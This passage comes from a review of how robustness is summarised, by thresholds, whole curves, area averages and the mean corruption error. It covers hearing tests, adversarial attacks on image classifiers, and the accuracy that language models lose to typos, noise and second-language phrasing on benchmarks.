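The slope can also differ between the groups that a study compares. In *Effect of Speech Material and Scoring Method on Psychometric Curves*, Stronks, van Deurzen and colleagues (2025) gave three Dutch speech tests to 18 people with cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve electrically) and 18 people of similar age with typical hearing. The implant users had higher thresholds and shallower curves, so the difference in thresholds describes only part of the contrast between the groups. Hu and colleagues warn that the standard analysis of thresholds assumes curves that have similar shapes and differ only in position, as the curves of the two imaginary models do.

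A threshold from a single short run can be unreliable too. In one of the experiments that Hu and colleagues reanalysed, one listener completed two runs of 20 sentences under the same conditions, and the thresholds were 2.1 and 4.6 dB. The experiment's seven listeners each did four runs per condition. With a female voice as the background noise, the average thresholds for two sound-processing methods differed by 0.9 dB, which was statistically significant but much smaller than the 2.5 dB difference between that one listener's two runs.

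Hearing researchers also have to decide how to score people who struggle even without noise. In the trial described in *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants*, researchers measured a threshold in noise only if the listener scored at least 50% in quiet, and otherwise recorded the threshold as 15 dB. The 50% requirement would suit language models tested against the fixed 50% mark, but recording 15 dB for everyone else has the same weakness as the substituted values in Reblitz-Richardson's noise experiments.

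*Age-Related Changes in the Perception of Emotions in Speech* uses a threshold halfway to chance, rather than the fixed 50% mark used in some other hearing studies. It places the threshold midway between chance, which was 20%, and the upper limit of each listener's fitted curve.

### The median adversarial distance

Adversarial perturbations are changes chosen to make a model fail. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, studied them in models that recognise handwritten digits. They ran many attacks on each image and recorded the size of the smallest change that produced a wrong answer. The median of these sizes is the median adversarial distance. The size counts as zero if the model already misreads the image and as infinity if every attack fails, so the median is the size of change at which accuracy is 50%.

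An adversarial-attack threshold resembles the LD50 more closely than a random-corruption threshold does. Each image has a single level at which attacks begin to succeed, because an attacker allowed to make a larger change can always use a smaller one. With random typos, a model can get an answer wrong at one corruption rate and right at a higher one. Lucky guesses also matter less under attack, since a strong attack can push accuracy below chance. One undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on a task with ten possible digits, where chance is 10%.

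Schott and colleagues preferred the median partly because accuracy at one fixed size of change, the more common summary, can depend heavily on the size chosen. They compared their program, Binary ABS, with an earlier one by Madry and colleagues. When an attacker could alter each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the earlier program kept 88% accuracy and Binary ABS kept 77%. With a limit of 0.35, Binary ABS would have been well ahead. The earlier program was optimised for 0.3, and its accuracy fell to 50% at about 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS.

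The median had the advantage of not being tied to the limit for which one program had been optimised. It also happened to favour Schott and colleagues' own program, and because the two curves cross, it doesn't show which program is better against smaller changes.

A 2018 competition ranked its entries by a median, under rules set out in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). For each image, the organisers would take the smallest successful change found by the five best attacks, or a cautious upper bound if every attack failed. A program's score would be the median over all images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry, which beat the runner-up by 11.41% in a competition with about 2,000 submissions. It calls the score a mean, although the published rules specify a median. Ranking that many submissions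 would have been hard without a single score.

An adversarial distance, like a corruption threshold, depends on how it is measured. An attack can show that a change of a certain size is enough to fool a model, but a better attack might need a smaller change. For the model by Madry and colleagues, an earlier test had given a median distance above 5, measured over the whole image. Schott and colleagues reduced it to 1.4 with a different attack. On an ordinary model, they found a median distance of 5.2 with random noise and 1.1 with the strongest combination of attacks. A model that withstands a lot of random damage may therefore still fail after a small, carefully chosen change.

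### Garg and Beck's threshold

Garg and Beck apply the idea to language models and number sequences. Their main small network, which continues number sequences, has ten layers and about 4 million parameters (the values it learns in training). It is attention-only, meaning it has the part of a standard language model that passes information between positions but not the layers that process each position separately. They also used a four-layer version to check that the main findings didn't depend on depth.

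Garg and Beck trained the network on 39,360 undamaged sequences, which either rose by a constant step, fell by a constant step, alternated between adding and subtracting, or rose by a step that grew by one each time.

The tests replaced some of the numbers in each sequence with zeros, with wrong numbers from within the sequence's range, or with wrong numbers from outside it. The corruption rate went from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, and the last number always stayed intact. The tests used 100 unseen sequences for each combination of sequence type, sequence length, kind of corruption and corruption rate.

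They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on sequences with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the numbers replaced by zeros, always with the original sequence as the target. Fine-tuning at 50% worked best, raising tolerance from 40% to 90% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning at 70% raised tolerance less and reduced clean accuracy to 92.2%. At 90%, the gain in tolerance was again smaller, and clean accuracy fell to 60.0%.

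Here the threshold summarises a large effect well. Its rise from 40% to 90% shows how far the curve moved, and is too large for any plausible measurement error to explain. Having one number per trained version also makes it easier to compare tolerance with other properties of the network. Garg and Beck measured how far the network's output departs from a straight-line response as damage displaces its internal state. That departure shrank most with fine-tuning at around 50%, which also gave the best tolerance.

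Garg and Beck describe the two thresholds as interpolated, but both are multiples of ten and coincide with tested rates, so it is safest to treat them as accurate only to one step of the grid. In another experiment in the same paper, where zeros replaced some of the numbers, the original network's accuracy was 94.9% at a corruption rate of 10%, 67.0% at 30% and 22.6% at 50%. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50% accuracy at a rate of about 38%, close to the reported 40%. The upper threshold may be censored, because 90% was the highest rate tested. This imprecision matters little for a shift of about 50 points, but thresholds rounded to the nearest ten couldn't separate two versions at 62% and 64%.

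A tolerance of 90% also depends on how repetitive the sequences are. When 90% of a 40-number sequence is damaged, four numbers survive. If the sequence rises by a constant step, any two of them and their positions are enough to work out the next number. With the same damage, the question about the last train to Leeds would have about four letters left, too few for anyone to answer it.

Garg and Beck set the threshold where accuracy falls to a fixed 50%, so clean accuracy has to be reported with it. The version fine-tuned at 90% corruption reaches 50% after losing only a sixth of its clean accuracy, whereas the original network has to lose half. The entry for the best version could read "90% of numbers replaced, 50% accuracy mark, clean accuracy 99.7%", and should also name the kind of replacement.

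A single threshold per model would leave out much of what Garg and Beck found in the five ready-made models. They tested Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B on up to 500 examples per task, at corruption rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. Reading comprehension was the most fragile task, and the harm at any given rate depended heavily on the kind of corruption.

One of the science questions asks which skin surface gives the most heat when George rubs his hands. Deleting words at a rate of 50% leaves "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" With scrambled spelling at the same rate, the second sentence begins "Wihch sikn surface wlil produce", which is still readable. When irrelevant sentences are added, the rate is the amount of added text relative to the original, so even a rate of 100% removes nothing. A threshold of 50% would mean something different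 in each case, and an average over the four types of corruption would have no clear unit.

Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on text damaged at several corruption rates. No single rate worked best, unlike with the small network. The training generally improved robustness, most clearly on reading comprehension and against deletion, replacement and scrambled spelling. Gains on science and commonsense questions were smaller and varied with the kind of damage. Irrelevant sentences left little room for improvement because the model already handled them well. In such cases, the half-loss level may lie beyond the tested range both before and after training, so the threshold would show no change even if accuracy had risen.

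## The case for reporting the whole curve

Two models can have the same half-loss level and behave very differently on either side of it. Suppose that at a corruption rate of r percent, a model keeps this share of its clean performance:

S(r) = 1/(1 + (r/40)^h).

At a rate of 40%, r/40 equals 1, so S is one half for any h. The exponent h sets how abruptly performance falls. The table compares a gradual model with h = 1 and an abrupt model with h = 4.

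| Corruption rate | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual model keeps | 88.9% | 66.7% | 50% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Abrupt model keeps | almost 100% | 94.1% | 50% | 16.5% | 5.9% |

The abrupt model does far better than the gradual model at 20% corruption and worse at 60%, yet both lose half their performance at the same corruption level. When two curves cross, the ranking depends on where the researcher measures, and this is the main objection to summarising a curve by any single point.

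Some studies of language models report a single point on the curve. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) presented results at one noise ratio, 0.2, and suggested that later work could try other levels.

Models can change rank even at low corruption rates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from three families with simulated typing errors. On clean Russian text, the Gemma family averaged 57.3 points across tasks and the Qwen family 55.0. With one typo for every ten words, Gemma fell to 50.5 and Qwen only to 52.4. In English, OLMo led Gemma 57.5 to 56.4 on clean text but trailed it 55.8 to 57.5 with typos. These leads are only one or two points, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank.

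The curves for different kinds of corruption can cross too. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with typos from three sources. Typos based on keyboard layouts did the most harm at a rate of 10%, those generated without regard to layout at 40%, and those collected from Wikipedia at 70%. The margins were again small, between 0.4 and 1.9 points.

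### Robustness curves under attack

The most developed argument for whole curves comes from research on adversarial attacks. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, objected that studies usually fixed both the size of the attacker's change and the way of measuring that size, and that both choices were somewhat arbitrary. They proposed plotting a classifier's error against every size of change, ε:

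R(ε) = the share of inputs that some change of size ε or less causes the classifier to get wrong.

This robustness curve plots errors instead of correct answers, so it rises where a corruption curve falls. Its left end, R(0), is the ordinary error rate.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that such curves can cross almost anywhere. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every size on the first list and the other has the lower error at every size on the second.

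The proof is by construction. In a small version of it, all the data lie on a number line, either left of −10 or right of +10. Classifier A puts its boundary between two classes at −10, classifier B puts its boundary at +10, and both label every point correctly. A point at −10.5 needs a push of only 0.5 to cross A's boundary, but more than 20 to cross B's. Small pushes can therefore cause errors only for A among the points on the left, and only for B among the points on the right.

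In this example, 10% of the data lies 0.5 units from A's boundary, 20% lies 1.5 units from B's, 20% lies 2.5 units from A's, and 20% lies 3.5 units from B's. The remaining 30% lies far from both boundaries.

| Largest push allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| B's error | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

A researcher who tests at sizes 1 and 3 will conclude that B is more robust, while one who tests at sizes 2 and 4 will conclude that A is. Testing more sizes doesn't rule out this disagreement, because the curves could cross again between the tested sizes.

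The proof shows only that crossings are possible. Risse and colleagues found them in real models when they compared four classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When an attacker could change each colour value by one step out of 255, the classifier trained on attacked images had the lowest error of the four, at 38%. It ranked third at four steps and last at eight, where its error was 92%. All three attack sizes are within the range that published studies use. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one attack size.

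Crossings also depend on how one measures the size of a change. Two common measures are the largest change to any single pixel and the straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all pixels. For a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, Göpfert and colleagues showed that switching between these measures only stretches or compresses the curve.

But the amount of stretching differs between classifiers. If a boundary depends on only one pixel, a point's distance from it is the same by both measures. If a boundary gives equal weight to two pixels, its largest-change distances are 71% of the straight-line distances, because changing both pixels by the same amount counts no more than changing one. Switching from straight-line distance to largest change therefore compresses the second classifier's curve and leaves the first's unchanged, which can create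 a crossing or remove one. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross by straight-line distance but not by largest change.

When a classifier's decision boundary is curved, whether its error rises abruptly or gradually can depend on how distance is measured. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at exactly the same straight-line distance from a parabola, so the error jumps from 0 to 100% at one size by that measure. The same points lie at various distances by the largest-change measure, and the error rises in steps.

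Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, restate the case with newer models under the heading "Robustness is a function, not a point." They used a standard set of attacks to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten sizes of change. When size was measured by straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places over that range. Ranks can exaggerate such instability, because models with nearly equal scores change places easily. But the reversal was substantial for one pair of defences, which kept 71% and 59% accuracy at the size used in the usual benchmark. At larger sizes, the second defence was more accurate.

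### From attacks to random typos

The central argument also applies to damaged text, because it needs only two curves that cross. The construction applies too if each question has its own breaking level, since questions with suitable levels can make two language models alternate in the same way as A and B.

The argument about measures of size applies only partly to language models. If two models read the same damaged questions and a researcher changes the horizontal axis from the share of letters damaged to the share of words damaged, both curves shift sideways together. Whichever model was ahead at a given level of damage stays ahead. Changing the procedure, for example from typos to deleted words, produces different questions and can change the ranking. Counting damage in tokens can also change the ranking if each model's own tokenizer is used, because each curve then stretches by its own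 amount, as the curves of linear classifiers do.

Other features of robustness curves depend on measuring worst-case accuracy, which can never rise as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) contrasts worst-case robustness with corruption robustness, which is average performance over ordinary kinds of damage.

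Average accuracy under random damage has no such guarantee. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions. Two small Gemma models scored above their clean baselines on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options. Gemma's average also rose with typos in the English results from Zhao and colleagues. These rises may be sampling error. When Kodavali and Singh repeated the corruption with three random seeds on a related test, scores typically varied by half a point to one point. Two corruption curves that lie close together may therefore cross several times by chance, so crossings need error estimates just as thresholds do.

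Attack curves are also much harder to measure. Risse and colleagues list the computation required as a limitation, since the researcher must search for the smallest successful change to each image. A random corruption curve needs only one more test run for each rate and seed, so computation is a weaker excuse for testing language models at a single level.

### Averaging over the curve

One compromise is to use every tested rate but still publish one number, by averaging performance over the curve. This is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. If the range runs from 0 to R, the average is

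(1/R) × ∫₀ᴿ S(r) dr.

For the gradual model, the average is (40/R) × ln(1 + R/40). An average has some advantages over a threshold because it exists even if the curve never reaches the halfway mark, and because an error at one tested rate affects only part of the result.

The drawback is that the average depends on the range of corruption levels. In the two-curve example, moving the end of the range from 50% to 100% reverses the ranking. The two models tie when the range ends at about 76%.

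| Rates included | Gradual model's average | Abrupt model's average |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 50% | 64.9% | 77.1% |
| All rates from 0 to 100% | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| 10%, 30% and 50% only | 60.5% | 68.2% |
| 10%, 40% and 70% only | 55.5% | 53.1% |

The last two rows use the non-zero corruption rates from Kodavali and Singh and from Zhao and colleagues. Both sets look reasonable, but a plain average over the first set favours the abrupt model, while a plain average over the second favours the gradual model.

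The half-loss level is the median of the questions' breaking levels, and the area under the curve is their mean, except that any question still unbroken at the end of the range is counted as breaking there. The gradual model keeps 28.6% of its performance at a rate of 100%, so an area measured only up to 50% leaves out the performance it keeps at higher rates. Worst-case curves largely avoid this problem because a large enough attack brings accuracy to zero.

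Scionis and colleagues score each defence by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary defence. On each image, the imaginary defence withstands the largest change that any defence in their pool can. The two defences whose ranking reversed beyond the benchmark size get almost equal scores, 59.5 for the early leader and 60.4 for the other. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a defence is better against small changes or large ones.

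An average also gives a weight to every level of damage, whether or not the researcher chose the weights deliberately. Equal weights suit users whose text is as likely to have 80% of its letters damaged as 5%, but few users have text like that. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs in the world, but their benchmark weights all of its severity levels equally.

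### The mean corruption error

That benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy image compression, to photographs at five severities each. Its summary score is the mean corruption error. For each kind of damage c, the researcher adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the total for a reference model, an older image classifier called AlexNet:

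CE(c) = [sum over s of E(s, c) for the model] / [sum over s of E(s, c) for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some kinds of damage are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

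The division also changes how much each kind of damage counts. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rate as 56.5% on brightened images and 92.3% on images with impulse noise, a scattering of wrongly coloured pixels. One percentage point of error on brightened images therefore adds about 1.6 times as much to the score as one point on images with impulse noise.

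The choice of baseline model can decide a close ranking, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". Imagine that model P gets 30% of brightened images and 60% of noisy images wrong, while model Q gets 40% and 48% wrong. Q has the lower plain average, at 44% against P's 45%. But when each error rate is divided by AlexNet's before averaging, P has the lower score, at 59.1 against Q's 61.4. Anyone building a language benchmark that combined typos with deleted words would face the same choice. Reporting the plain average too, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does for images, lets readers see whether the baseline affects the ranking.

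Like the fixed 50% mark, the mean corruption error mixes clean performance with robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore offer a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. The later ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but on the relative version they find almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet models. The newer models make fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they are more accurate overall.

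A single average can also hide an isolated weakness. SqueezeNet, a small classifier, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but has a mean corruption error of 104.4, compared with 100 for AlexNet. About half of that difference comes from compressed images, where SqueezeNet's error is 134% of AlexNet's.

### A threshold with a slope

Supporters of a single number can reply that readers will rank models anyway. If a paper prints only curves, readers have to pick a point or judge the areas by eye, and they will reach different rankings. Scionis and colleagues argue against single points, but they also end with one score per defence for each measure of size.

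When the curve has a simple shape, reporting its slope at the half-loss level recovers much of what the threshold leaves out. In the two-curve example, performance at that level falls by 100 × h/(4 × 40) percentage points for each extra point of corruption, or about 0.6 points for the gradual model and 2.5 for the abrupt one. Readers could tell the models apart from the entries "40%, slope 0.6" and "40%, slope 2.5", and anyone who knows the formula could redraw both curves.

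Two thresholds work equally well and are easier to explain. The gradual model keeps 90% of its clean performance up to a corruption rate of 4.4%, and the abrupt model up to 23.1%. Together with the half-loss level, r50, the 90% threshold, r90, gives the exponent:

h = ln 9 / ln(r50/r90).

The second number is imprecise. In the earlier example with 200 questions, the 18-point drop used to calculate the slope had a standard error of 2.7 points, or about 15% of the drop. A 90% threshold may be even less certain because it often falls on a flatter part of the curve.

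Both methods also assume that the curve follows the formula. If all models shared one curve, a single number would lose little information, and *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) reports something close to this for word-level noise, though not for character-level noise. A curve with a plateau would not follow the formula. For example, a model might keep 90% of its performance at a corruption rate of 4.4%, drop to 55% by a rate of 10%, stay there until 35% and reach 50% at 40%. It would have the same two thresholds as the gradual model, but the gradual model keeps 80% of its performance at a rate of 10%. A reader could spot the plateau only if the paper also listed the accuracy at each tested rate, which takes one table row per model for each task and kind of corruption.

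## The case for measuring loss at everyday levels of corruption

Most people make few or no mistakes when they type a question into a chatbot. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites earlier research that found typos in only about 14% of health-related searches. People who make so few mistakes need to know how much accuracy a model loses after one or two typos, and whether a typo can change the answer to their own question. It matters little to them whether the model collapses when 30% or 40% of the letters are wrong.

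Researchers can infer little about accuracy at low corruption rates from a half-loss level, because models with the same half-loss level can differ widely at those rates, as the gradual and abrupt models did. A full curve helps only if researchers test low enough rates, and many tests start at 10%.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning stays the same. The headline figures in the October 2026 version differ from those in older summaries.

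Romanou and colleagues altered prompts in four ways. Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, delete common words such as "of", and join or split words. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrasing rewords the question. The multiple-choice questions came from six benchmarks: MMLU (general academic knowledge), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logic).

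Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 2,400 questions with versions altered by typos or by deleting, merging or splitting words, to check that they were still answerable. GPT-5 flagged only five altered versions (0.2%) as having lost crucial information. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Five failures are far too few to explain accuracy drops of several points. But the judges saw each damaged question next to the original, which probably made the damaged version easier to understand.

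The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest word-level drop | Cause of that drop | Drop from typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 points | Stray spaces | 4.28 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 points | Typos | 9.32 points |
| Qwen-32b | 81.53% | 7.54 points | Typos | 7.54 points |
| Llama3.1-8b | 43.48% | 9.42 points | Stray spaces | 9.32 points |

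Each figure in the third column is the largest drop among six word-level changes, so it overstates the typical effect. Averaged over the six changes, Claude Opus 4.5 loses 3.2 points and GPT-5 loses 5.5. The 95% intervals for the largest drops overlap, running from 4.22 to 10.12 points for Claude and from 4.08 to 17.22 for GPT-5, and they reflect only the choice of benchmarks, so the evidence that Claude is sturdier is weak.

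The measured loss also depends on how the benchmarks are combined. When the six benchmarks count equally, Claude loses an average of about 5.1 points to typos, stray spaces and deleted words. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight, and left out replies from which they could not extract an answer. Claude's average loss was then 2.79 points. Having Claude write out its reasoning first reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.38 points.

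The same loss in points can also be a much larger share of one model's accuracy than of another's. Typos lowered the accuracy of both GPT-5 and Llama3.1-8b by 9.32 points. If random guessing scores about 25% on these tests, GPT-5 kept 81% of its above-chance accuracy, while Llama3.1-8b kept only about half.

The default typo setting is heavy for a test of realistic input. Each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, so the 11-word question about the last train to Leeds would have five or six words with typos on average. Someone who makes one typo in a sentence should expect a smaller loss than the table shows.

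Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of typos and padding characters per prompt, which comes closer to measuring everyday loss. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. Extra spaces and line breaks did little harm, but larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharp drops. They ran this test on only two open-weight models (models anyone can download), Llama3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, so it doesn't show how much accuracy Claude or GPT-5 would lose with one or two typos.

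A single kind of alteration also changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours as a change. With typos, the average rank correlation with the clean order was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. For six models, one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and one model overtaking two others gives 0.83. The typical change was therefore modest, and some of it may be chance, since two of the models were less than two points apart on clean text.

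### Hard questions and unstable questions

Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results into a part due to hard questions and a part due to changes in wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers question D correctly under alteration P, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term measures item difficulty, which is how much the average score across all wordings differs from question to question. The second measures how much the score varies between wordings of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

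Suppose a model sees 100 questions in several wordings each. It gets 60 questions right in every wording, 20 wrong in every wording, and the other 20 right in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the 20 unstable questions contribute to the second term. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the term is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the brittleness score is 0.05/0.21, or about 24%.

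Romanou and colleagues found brittleness scores of roughly a half for most open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones. But the score also depends on how many questions a model always gets wrong, so a better model can look more brittle. If the model in the example learned to answer 18 of the 20 questions it always gets wrong, its accuracy would rise to 88% and its brittleness score to 47%, even though its 20 unstable questions would stay the same.

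The results also come from a single run per wording. Many models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of the 20 unstable questions correctly, whatever the wording, the brittleness score would still be about 24%, but none of it would come from the wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the wording term as an upper bound. Separating wording from chance would take several runs of each wording.

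### Changed answers behind a stable score

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A researcher adds a typo to each question, after which 50 right answers turn wrong and 50 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 100 results have changed. If b is the share of questions that turn wrong and c is the share that turn right,

change in accuracy = c − b, and

share of results changed = b + c.

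A corruption curve shows only c − b, so the 50 answers that turned wrong and the 50 that improved cancel out, even though the improvements don't help the people who now get wrong answers. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list the handling of noisy input and the consistency of outputs as separate dimensions of robustness.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found many such changes when they put irrelevant text before a question and left the question intact. The text was about 10,000 tokens of made-up words built from random letters. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, and ran each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it.

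On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% without the extra text, and adding it changed average accuracy by 0.0 points. But the chance of a correct answer on each question rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points, and in the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by an average of 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier on individual questions, with an average change of 2.4 points and a drop of 10.0 points in the worst-affected tenth. Its average accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

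These figures include a correction for ordinary randomness. GPT-4.1's uncorrected average movement was 6.5 points, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that 2.2 of those would appear even if the extra text had no effect. Chance matters even more with single runs. If 100 of 1,000 questions are coin flips for a model, two runs on the same clean text will differ on about 50 of them, with about 25 changing from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. A count of changed answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also compares clean runs with each other.

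The changes were partly repeatable within each model. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's MMLU-Pro runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. The average correlation between different models was zero, so a researcher can't assume that questions fragile for one model will be fragile for another.

Even ten tokens of irrelevant text had a noticeable effect. A little reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 much more stable, though it still did much worse on some questions. Because Zhang and colleagues didn't damage the questions themselves, their results don't show how many answers a few typos would change.

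### Stable results on health tasks

Joshi describes a case where damaging the text turned a wrong answer into a right one. A medical abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm (an abnormal growth, such as a tumour). When the damage affected words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the labelled answer. The score improved because the damage removed the evidence for another reasonable answer, so the improvement does not indicate robustness.

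Joshi tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical language model, on judging the sentiment of tweets and classifying medical abstracts. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. Joshi added typos, deleted words or replaced them with words that sound alike. Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases (56%), which Joshi interprets as notable robustness.

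The 270 cases count the same condition once for each metric, such as accuracy and F1, so they are not separate tests. Counting each condition once leaves 72 cases, of which 40 (again 56%) were stable or better. That includes 15 of the 24 cases with typos but only 8 of the 24 with deleted words.

"Stable" also covers any loss smaller than 5% of the original score, so a model that fell from 80% to 76.1% would count as stable. In Brittlebench, typos cost Claude Opus 4.5 5.4% of its clean accuracy, which would only just count as a decrease under this rule. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their summaries suggest. Joshi's results are only a rough guide to everyday use, because two-thirds of the conditions had corruption rates of 20% or more.

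### Typos in second-language English

Everyday questions can have imperfections other than typos. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite questions in the style of beginners in English from eight first-language backgrounds, such as Arabic and Japanese. They then added typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and checked whether the combined loss equalled the sum of the separate losses.

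The table shows accuracy on MMLU. Its last row is an average over the eight first languages.

| Typo rate | 0% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, second-language phrasing | 70.4% | 69.8% | 67.8% | 66.0% |

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, but its losses are hard to interpret because its listed clean score is identical to Qwen2.5-7B's and doesn't fit well with its other results.

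For ChatGPT-5.2, typos at a rate of 10% lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas second-language phrasing alone lowered it by 15.3. At a typo rate of 70%, typos alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and typos and second-language phrasing together lowered it by 19.7, close to the 20.2-point sum of their separate losses. Liu and colleagues report that the combined loss falls short of the sum by about 11 points for this model, but the accuracies they list don't support so large a gap.

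On MT-Bench, which scores conversations, however, the combined loss for ChatGPT-5.2 was larger than the sum of the separate losses. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of alterations to Qwen3-8B, and some pairs reduced its MMLU accuracy by about 45%, far more than either alteration alone.

The large effect of phrasing suggests that testing only typos may greatly underestimate how much performance some users lose. But Liu and colleagues chose the lowest level of English proficiency partly to make the effect as large as possible. If the rewriting sometimes removed details needed to answer a question, part of the loss doesn't reflect a weakness in the model.

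The loss also depends on the kind of task. At a typo rate of 70%, ChatGPT-5.2 lost 4.9 points on MMLU but 25.5 on IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows precise instructions. On a programming test in Brittlebench, word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.56% to 1.83%. The model often copied these changes into its code, such as a variable name split in two, so the program failed even when its logic was sound.

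### The cost of measuring small losses

Small losses take many questions to detect. In the worked count, 100 of 1,000 results changed. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard error of √100 = 10 questions, or 1 percentage point. A measured change of zero is therefore compatible with a true loss of up to about 2 points, more than double what ChatGPT-5.2 lost on MMLU at a typo rate of 10%.

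If corruption changes the result on 10% of questions, a researcher needs about 7,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point loss in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point loss takes only about 630 questions, even if 20% of results change. Heavier corruption usually causes larger losses, which is a practical reason to include it.

Testing only at everyday levels of corruption may also fail to separate strong models from weak ones. At a typo rate of 10%, ChatGPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on MMLU and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.6, so neither looks clearly more robust. A difference appeared at 40%, where Qwen lost 3.6 points and ChatGPT only 1.8.

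Heavier damage doesn't always widen the gap between models, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 1.2 points more than ChatGPT-5.2 at a typo rate of 10%, and 1.4 points more at 70%. Differences under heavy damage can also depend partly on which option a model tends to pick when it can't work out the answer.

The newest model with graded typo results in these studies is ChatGPT-5.2. They have no such results for models released since mid-2026, so they can't show whether the latest models still lose accuracy at everyday typo rates.

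None of the three models in the MMLU table lost half its performance, even at a typo rate of 70%. At that rate, ChatGPT-5.2 still scored 80.8%, while halfway to chance would be 55.4%. The half-loss levels are therefore all recorded as ">70%", even though the models' losses at a typo rate of 40% ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

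## Whether different models follow the same curve shape

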